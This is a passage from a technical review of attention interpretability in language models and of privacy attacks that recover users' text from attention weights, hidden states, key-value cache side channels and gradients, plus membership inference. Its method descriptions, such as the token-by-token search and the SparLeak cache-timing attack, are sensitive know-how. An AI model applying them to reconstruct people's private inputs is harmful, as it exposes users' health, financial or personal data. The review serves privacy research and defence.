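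AT2 adds up the scores of separate sources, which can't be right when sources duplicate each other. If two sentences both state the answer, hiding either one changes little but hiding both changes a lot, and no pair of fixed scores predicts all three results. The tests also hide text the same way the training does, with a mask that stops all heads from attending to the hidden tokens. They show that attention weights can predict the effect of that mask, which is a stronger result than the early studies would have suggested, but they don't show what each head does with the text.

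### Blocking attention

Researchers can test a link by cutting it and comparing the model's output with and without it. They usually do this by setting the link's score to $-\infty$ before the softmax, just as programs do for later tokens. The link's weight becomes zero, and the other weights in the row grow so that the row still sums to 1. For example, blocking the first token in a row with weights 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 leaves 0, 0.731 and 0.269.

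*AtMan* (2023) compares rollout with a method that manipulates attention to parts of the input and measures the effect on the prediction. On text from SQuAD, a question-answering data set, the new method had a mean average precision of 73.7, against 23.1 for rollout. This measure rewards ranking the relevant words first. The comparison may overstate the new method's advantage, because its developers had to adapt rollout to a left-to-right model, where rollout is biased towards early tokens.

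Blocking an attention link can give misleading results. Blocking the link to an attention sink scales up all the other weights in the row, so the output may change drastically even though the sink carried no information. If backup heads take over, the output may change little even when the blocked link mattered. Blocking also puts the model in a state that never occurred in training.

### Thought anchors

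These problems make it useful to compare blocking with a test that leaves the model's internals alone. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) did so in *Thought Anchors* for reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. They wanted to find "thought anchors", the sentences that steer the rest of the reasoning. Their main model was R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which has 1,920 attention heads. They took one correct and one incorrect solution to each of ten hard mathematics problems. The solutions averaged 144 sentences.

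They measured a sentence's importance in three ways:

- *Attention patterns.* They averaged each head's table into a smaller one with a row and a column per sentence. They then computed how much attention each sentence gets from later ones, leaving out its close neighbours. Heads that concentrate on a few sentences are called receiver heads, and a sentence's score is its average attention from the strongest of them.
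- *Resampling.* They let the model continue 100 times from just before a sentence and 100 times from just after it, and compared the final answers. They ignored continuations that began with a sentence of similar meaning, since these say little about what happens without it.
- *Blocking.* They stopped all heads in all layers from attending to a sentence and measured how much the model's predictions changed in each later sentence.

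Receiver heads are a fairly stable group. When the problems were split in half, heads with concentrated attention in one half tended to have it in the other too (a correlation of 0.67). The 16 strongest also attended to similar sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60, although the figure for randomly chosen heads was 0.45.

The measures agreed, but weakly:

| Comparison | Average rank correlation |
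|---|---|
| Receiver heads and resampling | 0.22 |
| Receiver heads and blocking | 0.19 |
| Blocking and resampling | 0.20 |
| Blocking and resampling, sentences fewer than five apart | 0.34 |

The first correlation was positive in 18 of the 20 solutions and the third in 19, so the agreement is unlikely to be due to chance. But a correlation of 0.22 means one ranking accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other, and Bogdan and colleagues call it weak to moderate. They consider the agreement between blocking and resampling substantial, because resampling is noisy and the two methods measure partly different things. Blocking leaves the later text unchanged, so it captures only the blocked sentence's direct effects on later sentences. Resampling also captures effects that pass through the sentences in between, which may be why the two methods agree better at short range.

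Plans and expressions of doubt ("Wait...") ranked high with both receiver heads and resampling, while routine calculations ranked low. Receiver heads also attended strongly to sentences in which the model checks its work, but resampling showed that these sentences had little effect on the final answer, so someone who read only the attention patterns would have overrated them.

One example shows how the methods complement each other. The model has to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. It first multiplies five digits by four bits and gets 20, which is wrong because the leading digit 6 needs only three bits. Sentence 13 introduces the idea of converting the number to decimal first, which leads to the correct answer of 19. Resampling showed that this sentence sharply raised the chance of a correct answer. Blocking revealed a link from sentence 12, which casts doubt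 on the 20 bits, to sentence 43, which states the conflicting result of 19. The receiver heads mostly marked sentences that start a new stretch of calculation or state a key conclusion.

Bogdan and colleagues also switched off whole heads and let the model solve 32 problems again. Accuracy was 64.1% with all heads on.

| Heads switched off | Receiver heads | Other heads in the same layers |
|---|---|---|
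| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

Only the difference in the last row is clear, and it required switching off more than a quarter of the model. Receiver heads seem to matter more than others, but the model still performs well without many of them.

A sentence's position also affects its attention score. Later sentences spread their attention over more predecessors, which lowers the scores of late sentences, but late sentences are also closer on average to the sentences that attend to them, which raises their scores. Bogdan and colleagues found no sign that this explains their results, but they did not fully correct for it. Receiver-head scores need no extra runs of the model, so researchers could use them to pick candidates for tests that take more compute.

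### Why a head attends where it does

Blocking a link can show that it matters, but not why the head attended to that token. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) presents a method for finding out why, by splitting up the attention score before the softmax.

They first train sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few vectors called features. Ideally, each feature stands for something recognisable, such as "first name". Let $x_i$ be the hidden state at the token that attends and $x_j$ the one at the token it might attend to. If $W$ combines the head's query and key matrices, and $x_i \approx \sum_a u_a f_a$ and $x_j \approx \sum_b v_b f_b$, then, leaving aside the division by $\sqrt d$,

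$$\text{score} = x_i^{\top} W x_j \approx \sum_{a,b} u_a v_b\,\bigl(f_a^{\top} W f_b\bigr).$$

Each term belongs to a pair of features, one on the query side and one on the key side. The terms add up exactly to the score once we include the constant terms and the contribution from the part of the hidden states that the autoencoder misses. Sorting the terms by size shows which pairs contributed most to the head's attention to the token.

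Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary" with "Sue". The heads involved attend from the last "Mary" to "Sue". The table below shows roughly what the pairs behind this attention look like. Its numbers are invented, but the pattern of large and small terms is the one Kamath and colleagues describe.

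| Feature at "Mary" | "Comes after 'Mary'" (at "Sue") | "Name of an aunt or uncle" (at "Sue") |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| "Name of an aunt or uncle" | 0.2 | 2.0 |

The head attends to "Sue" for two independent reasons, ordinary induction and a search for names of aunts and uncles. Someone who saw only the large weight would not suspect the second.

The researchers tested such explanations by changing the features. In a similar prompt about "Aunt Sally", they removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from the keys of the relevant heads, about 3% to 10% of all heads. The model then predicted common names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally". When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many heads for the same effect, presumably because the frozen heads could no longer compensate.

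Kamath and colleagues studied how a model answers questions such as whether a banana is yellow. They found that some heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and other heads do so when they clash. They had expected the model to work out the banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question, but found no clear evidence of that. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads moved the attention and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads distinguish "18+5=23" from "18+6=23".

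The method also estimates what each link is used for. It calculates a head's contribution to a feature in the next layer by multiplying the attention weight by how strongly the head's value and output matrices turn the source feature into that feature. Like gradient-weighted attention, this accounts for the length and direction of the vector the head passes on, but it does so for one feature at a time.

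Scores only partly explain a weight, because the weight also depends on the other scores in its row. A complete explanation would also have to cover why the head did not attend elsewhere. Kamath and colleagues can see the pairs that lower a score but must look for the important ones by hand. In some prompts, they can't see the next step because the autoencoder fails to capture part of the hidden state. The evidence consists of selected case studies, and outsiders can't repeat them on Haiku because its parameters are secret.

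Related methods can work on open models. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) look for low-dimensional signals written at one token that make a head attend to that token from another. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) turns pairs of features into readable rules, roughly of the form "if *a* came earlier and *b* comes now, make this output more or less likely".

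### Training models with fewer links

All these methods work on models whose heads spread attention over many tokens. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) instead removed attention links from a trained model, aiming to keep only the links it needs so that people can read them. Designers of faster models also remove attention links, but for speed.

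A softmax can make a weight tiny but never exactly zero. Draye and colleagues therefore multiply each weight by a gate that is either 0 (closed) or 1 (open), and the query and key set the probability that it is open. Further training minimises the expected number of open gates, on the condition that the prediction error stays below a chosen limit. The penalty on open gates rises automatically when the error is under the limit and falls when the error exceeds it.

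| | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention links that remain | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Prediction error before | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Limit on the error afterwards | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Training time on one H100 processor | 7 days | 14 days |

In a text of 64 tokens, the length used for GPT-2, an average head keeps fewer than ten links. Both models ended within 0.01 of their limits, which allow perplexity to rise by about 2% for GPT-2 and 4% for OLMo-7B, though the paper describes this as keeping the original performance. OLMo's results on standard benchmarks stayed close to the original's. In a preliminary test, a sparse Llama 3.2 1B found information hidden in texts of up to 8,192 tokens about as often as an ordinary one (91.9% against 91.8%).

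The remaining patterns are much easier to study. Draye and colleagues needed 61 heads in the original GPT-2 to explain 90% of its preference for the right letter in a copying task, but only 9 in the sparse version, and those 9 looked more clearly like induction heads. Across all tasks, explanations of the sparse models used 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links. As with gated attention, a head that can close its gates doesn't need an attention sink, and GPT-2's sink vanished from layer 5 on, counting from zero.

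But the sparse model relies on partly different heads and links from the original. When Draye and colleagues ranked heads by importance on two tasks, only 40% to 50% of the top heads were the same in both versions of GPT-2. Of the links that the sparse heads kept, 5% to 10% were among the strongest in the corresponding original heads, compared with 2% to 5% for randomly matched heads. A clear pattern in the sparse model is therefore weak evidence about how the original works. An operator who wants readable attention would have to deploy the sparse version and would still have to test what each remaining link does.

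The extra training also requires access to the model's parameters, which limits who can use the method. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, names the need to fine-tune an already trained language model as the main limitation. It compares the method with weight-sparse training, which sets most of a model's parameters, not its attention weights, to zero. Weight-sparse training also produces much smaller circuits, but it is unstable and hard to scale up.

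## How much of the input can be recovered from attention weights?

In the studies discussed so far, the researcher already has the text. For privacy, it matters whether someone who obtains attention weights without the text, perhaps from a debugging log, can reconstruct it. That depends mainly on whether they also have the model that produced the weights.

### Testing one token at a time

In a model that generates text from left to right, row $i$ of a first-layer attention pattern depends only on tokens 1 to $i$. Someone who has the model and the exact attention weights can therefore work through the text in order. Once they know the first $i-1$ tokens, they try every token in the vocabulary at position $i$, compute the row each would produce, and keep the one that matches.

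Recovering the text one position at a time makes the search far smaller. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token texts, which is too many to test. The position-by-position search takes at most 50,000 attempts per position, or 500,000 for the whole text.

The search can't start with the first row, because its only weight is always 1. In many models, every text begins with the same marker, so the attacker already knows the first token. Without such a marker, the attacker must test the first two tokens together against the second row, which means up to 2.5 billion pairs. That is still feasible, because they can compute every token's query and key once in advance.

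Here is a small example with one head, queries and keys of length 1, and no position information. The opening marker has a key of 0, and the vocabulary has three other tokens:

| Token | Query | Key |
|---|---|---|
| red | 1 | 1 |
| car | 1 | 2 |
| the | 2 | 0.5 |

Suppose the hidden text is "red car". In the second row, "red" scores 0 against the marker and 1 against itself. But "the" also scores 0 and 1, since $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, so the second row rules out only "car". The attacker keeps both candidates and moves on to the third row:

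| Text after the marker | Second row | Third row |
|---|---|---|
| red car | 0.269, 0.731 | 0.090, 0.245, 0.665 |
| the car | 0.269, 0.731 | 0.100, 0.164, 0.736 |

The observed third row matches "red car", and no other pair of tokens reproduces both rows.

Ties like this should be much rarer in a real model, which has many heads. GPT-2 small has 12 per layer, so the second row gives 12 independent numbers in the first layer alone, and the tenth row gives 108. The search also works on a later layer, because each row still depends only on its own token and earlier ones, but the attacker then has to run the model up to that layer for each candidate. In an encoder such as BERT, each row depends on the whole text, but the ratio of two weights in a first-layer row depends only on the attending token and the two tokens it attends to.

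Rounding the weights can make the search fail. The earlier example of a 1,000-token row with an attention sink becomes 0.957 followed by 999 zeros when rounded to three decimals. Charts that average the weights over all heads also discard most of the numbers the attacker needs.

*PermLLM* (2024) describes a method for running a language model so that the provider does not see the user's text and the user does not see the provider's parameters. For speed, the method reveals attention scores in shuffled order. *PermLLM* concedes that an adversary with exponential computing power could in theory try all possible inputs until one gives the same set of scores, though this is an argument rather than an experimental result.

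An adversary who had the parameters and received the scores row by row might need far less power than that, because shuffling a row doesn't change which numbers it contains, and each new row adds only one unknown token. *PermLLM* avoids the problem by revealing the shuffled scores only to the user, who already knows the text. *CENTAUR* (2024), which also shuffles intermediate values for private inference, reports withstanding three reconstruction attacks. Two adjust a guessed text until its values match, and the third trains a model to invert the values. Their failure doesn't show that a search exploiting the order of the tokens would also fail.

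### What the weights reveal without the model

Without the model's parameters, nobody can tell from attention weights alone which words the text contained. Suppose someone swaps the vectors for "tea" and "war" in a model's vocabulary. For a text about tea, the altered model produces exactly the attention weights that the original produces for the same text with "war" in place of "tea". Someone who doesn't know which model produced the weights therefore can't tell which of the two texts it was given.

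The structure of the text can be recovered from attention weights. The size of a table of weights gives the number of tokens. If a passage of 20 tokens repeats immediately, induction heads attend from each token in the copy to the position 19 places back, producing a diagonal stripe in the table. In BERT, columns with large weights can show where the separator tokens are, and therefore where one passage ends and the next begins.

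An outsider who can link some attention patterns to known texts can learn more by training a classifier on those examples. This doesn't require the model's parameters, but the classifier can only recognise the kinds of text it was trained on.

### Are language models invertible?

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove for hidden states what the token-by-token search needs for attention weights. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. They show that in a standard left-to-right transformer, two different texts almost surely give different hidden states at the last token. The proof has three steps:

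1. For any two texts, take the squared distance between their last hidden states as a function of the model's parameters. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so thin that randomly drawn parameters have probability zero of landing in it.
2. The distance is not zero everywhere. If the texts first differ at position 5, for example, one can choose parameters that make a head attend almost entirely to position 5 and copy what is there.
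3. Training starts from random parameters, and no finite number of gradient steps moves them into the thin set, except with probability zero.

The first step also applies to attention weights, because the softmax is real-analytic. The second step fails for single-token texts, whose only weight is 1 whatever the parameters. For longer texts, parameters that give different tables are easy to find, so the proof probably carries over, but Nikolaou and colleagues don't claim this.

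A theorem about exact numbers doesn't guarantee that the differences between hidden states are large enough to measure. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore compared billions of pairs of texts on six language models and found no pair whose last hidden states were within $10^{-6}$ of each other. A model can be deliberately built to have exceptions. For example, if two tokens have identical embedding vectors, replacing one with the other doesn't change the hidden states. Rounding parameters to a few bits, as many operators do to save memory, also breaks an assumption of the proof.

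Their algorithm, SIPIT, recovers a text by the same left-to-right search, but compares hidden states instead of attention rows. It needs the hidden states of all positions in one layer. The theorem implies that the last position's hidden state alone determines the text, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave finding an efficient way to recover the text from that state to later work.

### When sparse attention leaves traces in memory

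Information about attention can also leak through the hardware. While writing a response, a model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. Full attention reads the whole cache at every step, whatever the weights are. Sparse attention saves time by estimating which tokens matter and reading only those, so the parts of memory it reads depend on the text.

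*SPARLEAK* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) exploits this using a second program on the same graphics processor. The program measures delays in its own memory accesses, which change when it competes with the model for the hardware. From these delays, it infers roughly which blocks of the cache the model has used, even though it can't read the model's memory.

The attack assumes that every request begins with the same system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and that the attacker knows it. The attacker monitors only the part of the cache that belongs to this prompt, and infers the user's words from which parts of the prompt they attend to. In one example with a prompt of about 2,000 tokens, the model selected the top 10% of prompt tokens for each query token. Two queries that differed only in whether they mentioned obesity or asthma produced visibly different selections.

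Before the attack, Chen and colleagues train one classifier to infer attributes of the query, such as an illness, and another to identify each token of the response. On average, the first classifier is right 90.9% of the time and the second recovers 87.3% of the tokens. These averages cover three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, three types of sparse attention, and data on health, finance and law. The table shows some results for LLaMA3-8B with a type of sparse attention that scores blocks of tokens.

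| Attribute (number of options) | Random guess | True selection of tokens | Raw memory trace | Full attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illness (60) | 1.7% | 92.1% | 66.5% | 88.4% |
| Age group (8) | 12.5% | 81.3% | 59.7% | 77.9% |
| Gender (2) | 50.0% | 99.9% | 80.6% | 99.7% |
| Blood type (8) | 12.5% | 95.3% | 78.7% | 92.0% |
| Entity in a financial question (70) | 1.4% | 86.1% | 69.4% | 82.0% |

The raw trace is less accurate because each block of memory holds the keys and values of several tokens. The full attack also estimates how the reads were spread within each block. Across all tests, it came within about 2.5 percentage points of a classifier given the true selection, so noise in the hardware measurements offers little protection.

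The true selection is much less detailed than an attention pattern. It records only whether each head read a token while the model wrote its response, not how much weight the token received. An attacker can still identify a great deal from it, at least after seeing many similar examples.

The attack may be weaker against ordinary users than it was in the tests. The health data consisted only of attribute values, which the researchers turned into queries using templates generated by a language model. The classifier's training queries therefore closely resembled the test queries, while real patients would phrase their questions more freely. To recover responses, the classifier chose from a limited set of tokens drawn from its training examples, which is easier than choosing from the full vocabulary. At 87.3% accuracy, a 300-token response would contain about 38 errors, although much of it would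 probably be readable.

Keeping the model secret does little to prevent this attack because, unlike the token-by-token search, it needs examples instead of the model's parameters. Chen and colleagues tested this by assuming that the attacker knew neither the parameters nor the sparse-attention settings, and trained the classifiers on traces from their own queries to the same service. Success fell by at most 1.28 percentage points for attributes and 1.54 for responses.

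The defence replaced some of the selected tokens with random ones. Success in the next table is the average for attributes and responses on the financial data. ROUGE measures how closely the model's answers overlap with reference answers.

| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, 30% replaced | ROUGE, no defence | ROUGE, 30% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongChat-7B | 89.5% | 76.2% | 0.43 | 0.21 |
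| LLaMA3-8B | 90.1% | 72.7% | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.2% | 76.0% | 0.42 | 0.26 |

Replacing 30% of the tokens cuts LLaMA3-8B's ROUGE score by two thirds, yet the attack still succeeds almost three quarters of the time, so few operators would accept this defence. Chen and colleagues also suggest separating customers' programs on the hardware. This would block the measurement without changing the answers, but it needs support from the hardware or the serving software. Reading extra parts of the cache as a decoy would also hide the selection, but sparse attention would lose some of the speed it gains.

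### Finding a record among the examples in a prompt

Sometimes an attacker already has a record, such as one patient's data, and only wants to know whether it was in the input. This is a particular concern with tabular foundation models, transformers that take a table of labelled rows as context and predict the label of a new row. They don't need retraining for each table, so the private records are in the prompt rather than the training data.

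Such a leak could occur through attention, because that is how the new row gets its information about the labelled rows. In some of these models, a late layer works much like a vote in which each labelled row counts in proportion to its attention weight. An attacker could submit the suspected record as the new row and check whether one labelled row gets an unusually large weight. This wouldn't prove that the record is in the table, since a very similar record could also get a large weight. Anyone who can read the weights can usually read the table as well, so the risk is greatest when the weights leak without the table.

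The model's output can reveal the same fact without access to attention weights. *TabPATE* (2026) tests this by building many practice contexts, half with the suspected record and half without it. For each half, it fits a bell curve to a measure such as the model's confidence, then checks which curve fits the observed value better. If the values centre on 3 with the record and on 1 without it, both with a standard deviation of 1, an observed value of 2.8 is about five times as likely with the record as without it.

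The strongest attack in *TabPATE* also adds the attacker's own examples to the context. It reached an average AUROC of 0.96 and detected 75.4% of the records present at a false-positive rate of 1%. Averages can hide the records most at risk, and *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (2026) measured the risk for each record, again from the model's confidence. For the most vulnerable records, the attack's accuracy approached 100% on two current models, TabPFN v3 and TabICL v2. An operator who hides a tabular model's attention weights therefore still has to protect its predictions.

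### Hidden states reveal more than attention weights

For short texts, hidden states contain many more numbers than attention weights do. In GPT-2 small, each token's hidden state has 768 numbers at each layer, while the second token's attention weights give only 12 independent numbers per layer. In split inference, the text stays on the user's device, which runs the first layers of a model and sends the resulting hidden states to a server that runs the rest.

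*What Does the Server See?* (2026) considers a server that follows the rules but tries to reconstruct the input from what it receives. The paper reports that a fairly simple search works very well on Qwen3 and Falcon3 models of several sizes. The search looks for vectors that would produce the observed hidden states, then replaces them with the nearest real tokens.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, studied a search of this kind on the last layer of GPT-2 small. For each position, the search starts with an arbitrary vector and adjusts it until the model's hidden state comes close to the leaked one. It then tests the nearest tokens in the vocabulary and keeps the first that reproduces the leaked state. With up to 2,000 tokens to test, the search recovered 66.9% of ten-token web texts exactly. With up to 10,000 tokens and twice as many adjustment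 steps, it recovered 97.5%.

Most errors involved common function words, whose vectors lie close together, while content words were recovered almost perfectly. An attacker can tell when the search has failed, because the first wrong token makes the recomputed hidden states deviate from the leaked ones. By the end of the text, the accumulated error in a failed recovery was roughly ten orders of magnitude larger than in a correct one.

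On 100 of these texts, SIPIT recovered every one and took 0.65 seconds per token, compared with 17.8 or 30.6 seconds for the slower method, depending on its settings. SIPIT is faster because it tests real tokens throughout the search, not only at the end. The model was small and the texts were very short, but the results match the theory that an attacker with the parameters and one layer's hidden states essentially has the text.

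Inputs can also be recovered from the model's output. *GPT, But Backwards* (2025) describes a method that searches for the input that produced a given output. It exactly recovered 79.5% of random inputs of up to ten tokens. The method needs the model's parameters, and it works most reliably when it has the logits as well as the text. The attacks on hidden states and outputs don't use attention weights, so hiding the attention weights would not stop them.

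### Reading the key-value cache

A key-value cache is at least as sensitive as hidden states, and Nikolaou and colleagues name a leaked cache as one way an attacker could get the data SIPIT needs. In the first layer of a standard model, a token's key depends only on the token and its position. Someone with the parameters can compute the keys of all 50,000 vocabulary tokens at that position and find the match, without knowing the rest of the text. Recovering a token from attention weights is harder because each row of weights combines the token's query with the keys of all tokens before it.

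SparLeak detects which parts of the cache the model uses, not what is stored in them. It therefore depends on attention, although the attacker never obtains an attention weight. Chen and colleagues also list attacks that measure how quickly a response begins. If a service has already cached the opening of one user's prompt, it responds sooner to another user's prompt with the same opening. This timing difference reveals that the two prompts share an opening, but it doesn't depend on how the model distributes its attention.

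### Gradients

Gradients can leak text or images during training. In federated learning, several participants train a shared model on private data and send only their gradients to a server. Image transformers cut an image into patches and treat the patches as tokens. *APRIL* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) showed that an attention layer's gradients can reveal the layer's exact input in some of these models.

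Let $z$ be the input to the attention layer, with one column per patch, and let $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ be the matrices that turn it into queries, keys and values. If $\ell$ is the training loss, then

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z}\,z^{\top} = W_Q^{\top}\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W_Q} + W_K^{\top}\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W_K} + W_V^{\top}\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W_V}.$$

The server has everything on the right-hand side, since it has the parameters and the participant sends their gradients. If it also has $\partial \ell/\partial z$, it only has to solve a system of linear equations for $z$. With single numbers instead of matrices, if $\partial \ell/\partial z$ were 0.5 and the right-hand side were 1.5, $z$ would be 3.

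The missing gradient comes from the position vectors. Many image transformers learn a vector for each position and add it to the patch there. A small change to a position vector has the same effect on the loss as the same change to $z$, so the two have the same gradient, and the participant sends the position vector's gradient too. Lu and colleagues suggest using fixed position vectors or keeping the gradients of learned ones on the participant's device.

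The exact solution works only if the position vectors feed directly into the attention layer. Standard vision transformers normalise the input first, so an attack on them has to search for an image whose gradients match the observed ones.

The equation in APRIL ("Attention Privacy Leakage") requires only that queries, keys and values are linear functions of the same input. It would still hold if the model replaced the softmax with a different way of combining the three, so the leak does not come from attention weights, despite the name.

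In split training, the server receives hidden states from the participant and sends gradients back. *LLM-Attack Suite* (2026) measured what the gradients add to a leak of hidden states by comparing an attacker who sees only the hidden states with one who sees both. It tested GPT-2 with the split after the sixth layer, and each attacker could consider 32 candidate tokens per position.

| What the attacker sees | Tokens recovered | Documents recovered without error |
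|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 94.20% | 13.71% |
| Hidden states and gradients | 97.38% | 37.77% |

A small gain in per-token accuracy makes recovering a whole document much more likely, because every token must be right. If errors were independent, a 35-token document would be recovered perfectly about 12% of the time at the first rate and 40% at the second. The attackers in this test only observe, but *What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which a malicious server steers what the participant's layers learn and then rebuilds the private inputs.

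## Do attention patterns show whether a text was in the training data?

Membership inference tries to determine whether a text was in a model's training data by examining the model. Texts in the training data are called members, and all others are non-members. A novelist might use it to investigate whether a company trained a model on her books without permission. A hospital might check for its patient records, and a researcher might check whether the training data included the answers to a benchmark.

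Most methods for detecting whether a text was in the training data use only the model's output. The simplest uses the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the text, on the assumption that models better predict texts they were trained on. But some texts are easy to predict even for a model that wasn't trained on them, so other methods compare the loss with that of a second model, or with how far a compression program can shrink the text.

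*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tested five output-based methods on Pythia, a family of open models with up to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's developers trained it on the Pile, a public collection of about 800 GB of text and code with a randomly chosen test set. No method reached an AUROC of 0.6 in any domain except GitHub code.

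Duan and colleagues give two main reasons. The model is trained on most texts only about once, among an enormous number of others. Texts outside the training data (non-members) also share a lot of wording with texts in it. In the average non-member from Wikipedia, 32.5% of seven-word sequences (7-grams) also occur somewhere in the training data, and for GitHub the figure is 76.9%.

Attention patterns might contain a signal that the output lacks. Two papers published in 2026, AttenMIA and memTrace, report much higher scores for attacks that use these patterns.

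### Why familiar text might get sharper attention

*Neural Breadcrumbs* (Makhija, Arivazhagan and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea behind memTrace. If a model was trained on a text repeatedly, its attention heads can learn exactly which earlier tokens help predict the next one. Their attention should then concentrate on those tokens, and spread more widely in an unfamiliar text.

A common measure of spread is the entropy of a row of weights, $-\sum_j a_j \log_2 a_j$. It is highest when all weights are equal and 0 when one token has all the weight.

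| Row of weights | Entropy (bits) | Distance from an even row (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 1.36 | 0.64 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.24 | 1.76 |

The last column is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the row and an even one. It is 0 when the two rows are identical and grows as they differ more. In *AttenMIA*, Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues (2026) computed this divergence for the open model OPT-6.7B on a set of Wikipedia texts. Members had sharper attention on average in every layer, though the difference was small in some.

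Attention sinks complicate this measure, because a head with nothing relevant to attend to also has a very sharp row. If heads respond to less in unfamiliar text, non-members could have the sharper rows. The hypothesis that members have sharper rows is plausible, but the opposite result would also have been easy to explain.

### A head involved in reciting memorised text

The most direct evidence on attention and memorisation concerns passages that a model can recite. Being recitable is a much stricter condition than being in the training data, because a model can't reproduce most of the texts it was trained on.

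Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, studied GPT-Neo 125M, a small model also trained on the Pile. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of passages from the Pile and had it generate the next 50. They counted 442 passages as memorised because the model reproduced all 50 tokens. For 12,422 others, it got no more than the first 10 tokens right. The memorised passages included boilerplate such as newsletter sign-up forms, trademark notices and web page code, and the most frequent passage in the collection occurs 40,382 times in the Pile.

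The researchers then asked which parameters would have to change for the model to forget a memorised passage while continuing other passages as before. The gradients for this goal were largest in the value matrix of head 2 in layer 1, counting from zero. Ten steps of updating only the 0.1% of parameters with the largest gradients made the model forget memorised passages more thoroughly than updating all parameters did, and changed its continuations of other passages less. Updating a random 0.1% of parameters did not work.

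This intervention shows that the selected parameters matter, but they are spread over many parts of the model, so it doesn't isolate the head's effect. Another test, which swapped internal values between runs on original and altered passages, pointed to other components. The evidence for what Stoehr and colleagues call a "memorisation head" is therefore only suggestive.

The head attends mainly to the rarest tokens in a passage, with a correlation of −0.97 between the attention a token receives and how common it is. In a sign-up form for a newsletter about Washington politics, it attends to "Washington", "Subscribe" and "email". The word "email" came about 20 tokens before the model began to write, but when the researchers replaced it with a random token, the model recited 45 fewer tokens correctly. They suggest that the model might use a passage's rare tokens as a signature to look up what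 comes next.

Even so, this head attending to "email" doesn't show that the model has memorised the text. Stoehr and colleagues measured the head's preference for rare tokens across their whole collection of passages, most of which the model could not recite. All the passages were in the training data, so the study can't show how attention differs between texts that were in it and texts that weren't.

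### How AttenMIA works

AttenMIA requires white-box access. It turns the attention patterns for a text into a long list of numbers and trains a classifier on them.

**Comparing layers.** The first group of numbers compares each head's pattern with that of the head with the same number in the next layer. The method computes the correlation between the two tables, the overall size of their difference and the average KL divergence between matching rows. It also computes each row's centre of attention, $c_i = \sum_j j\,A_{ij}$, which is the average position the row attends to, and records the mean and variance of how far this centre moves between the layers. For a single row, with invented weights:

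| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 5 in layer 3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| Head 5 in layer 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 3.4 |

The centre moves by 1.8 positions, and the KL divergence between the two rows is 1.17 (with natural logarithms).

The second group measures how the attention patterns change when the text is altered. The method drops tokens at fixed positions, replaces tokens with unrelated ones, or puts an unrelated non-member text in front. For each alteration and each head, it records the average KL divergence between the original attention rows and the new ones.

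Zaree and colleagues train a small neural network to tell members from non-members, using texts with known labels. They train it on four fifths of the texts, test it on the remaining fifth, and repeat this until every fifth has been the test set. They report separate results for the two groups of features.

In a model with 24 layers of 16 heads, the first group has $5 \times 23 \times 16 = 1{,}840$ numbers and the second has $3 \times 24 \times 16 = 1{,}152$. A classifier with this much information about each text can pick up almost any systematic difference between the two sets, even one unrelated to training.

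On 32-token texts from WikiMIA, a widely used test set, the layer comparisons averaged an AUROC of 0.99 over five models and caught 87.3% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. The strongest output-based method averaged 0.90 and caught fewer than 20%. On MIMIR, a test set that Duan and colleagues built from the Pile, the features from altered texts averaged an AUROC of 0.87 for Pythia-6.9B, with 1.0 on GitHub and 0.73 on Wikipedia.

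### Features without a clear meaning

Zaree and colleagues compared heads with the same number in adjacent layers, expecting members to produce more consistent patterns from one layer to the next. But sharing a number doesn't give two heads a shared function. Swapping heads 5 and 9 in layer 4, along with their matrices, would leave the model's output unchanged, yet it would change every feature that compares them with the heads of the same numbers in layers 3 and 5. The features therefore depend partly on an arbitrary numbering. They can still be useful to a classifier, because the numbering stays fixed within one model, but they don't measure how consistently the model processes a text.

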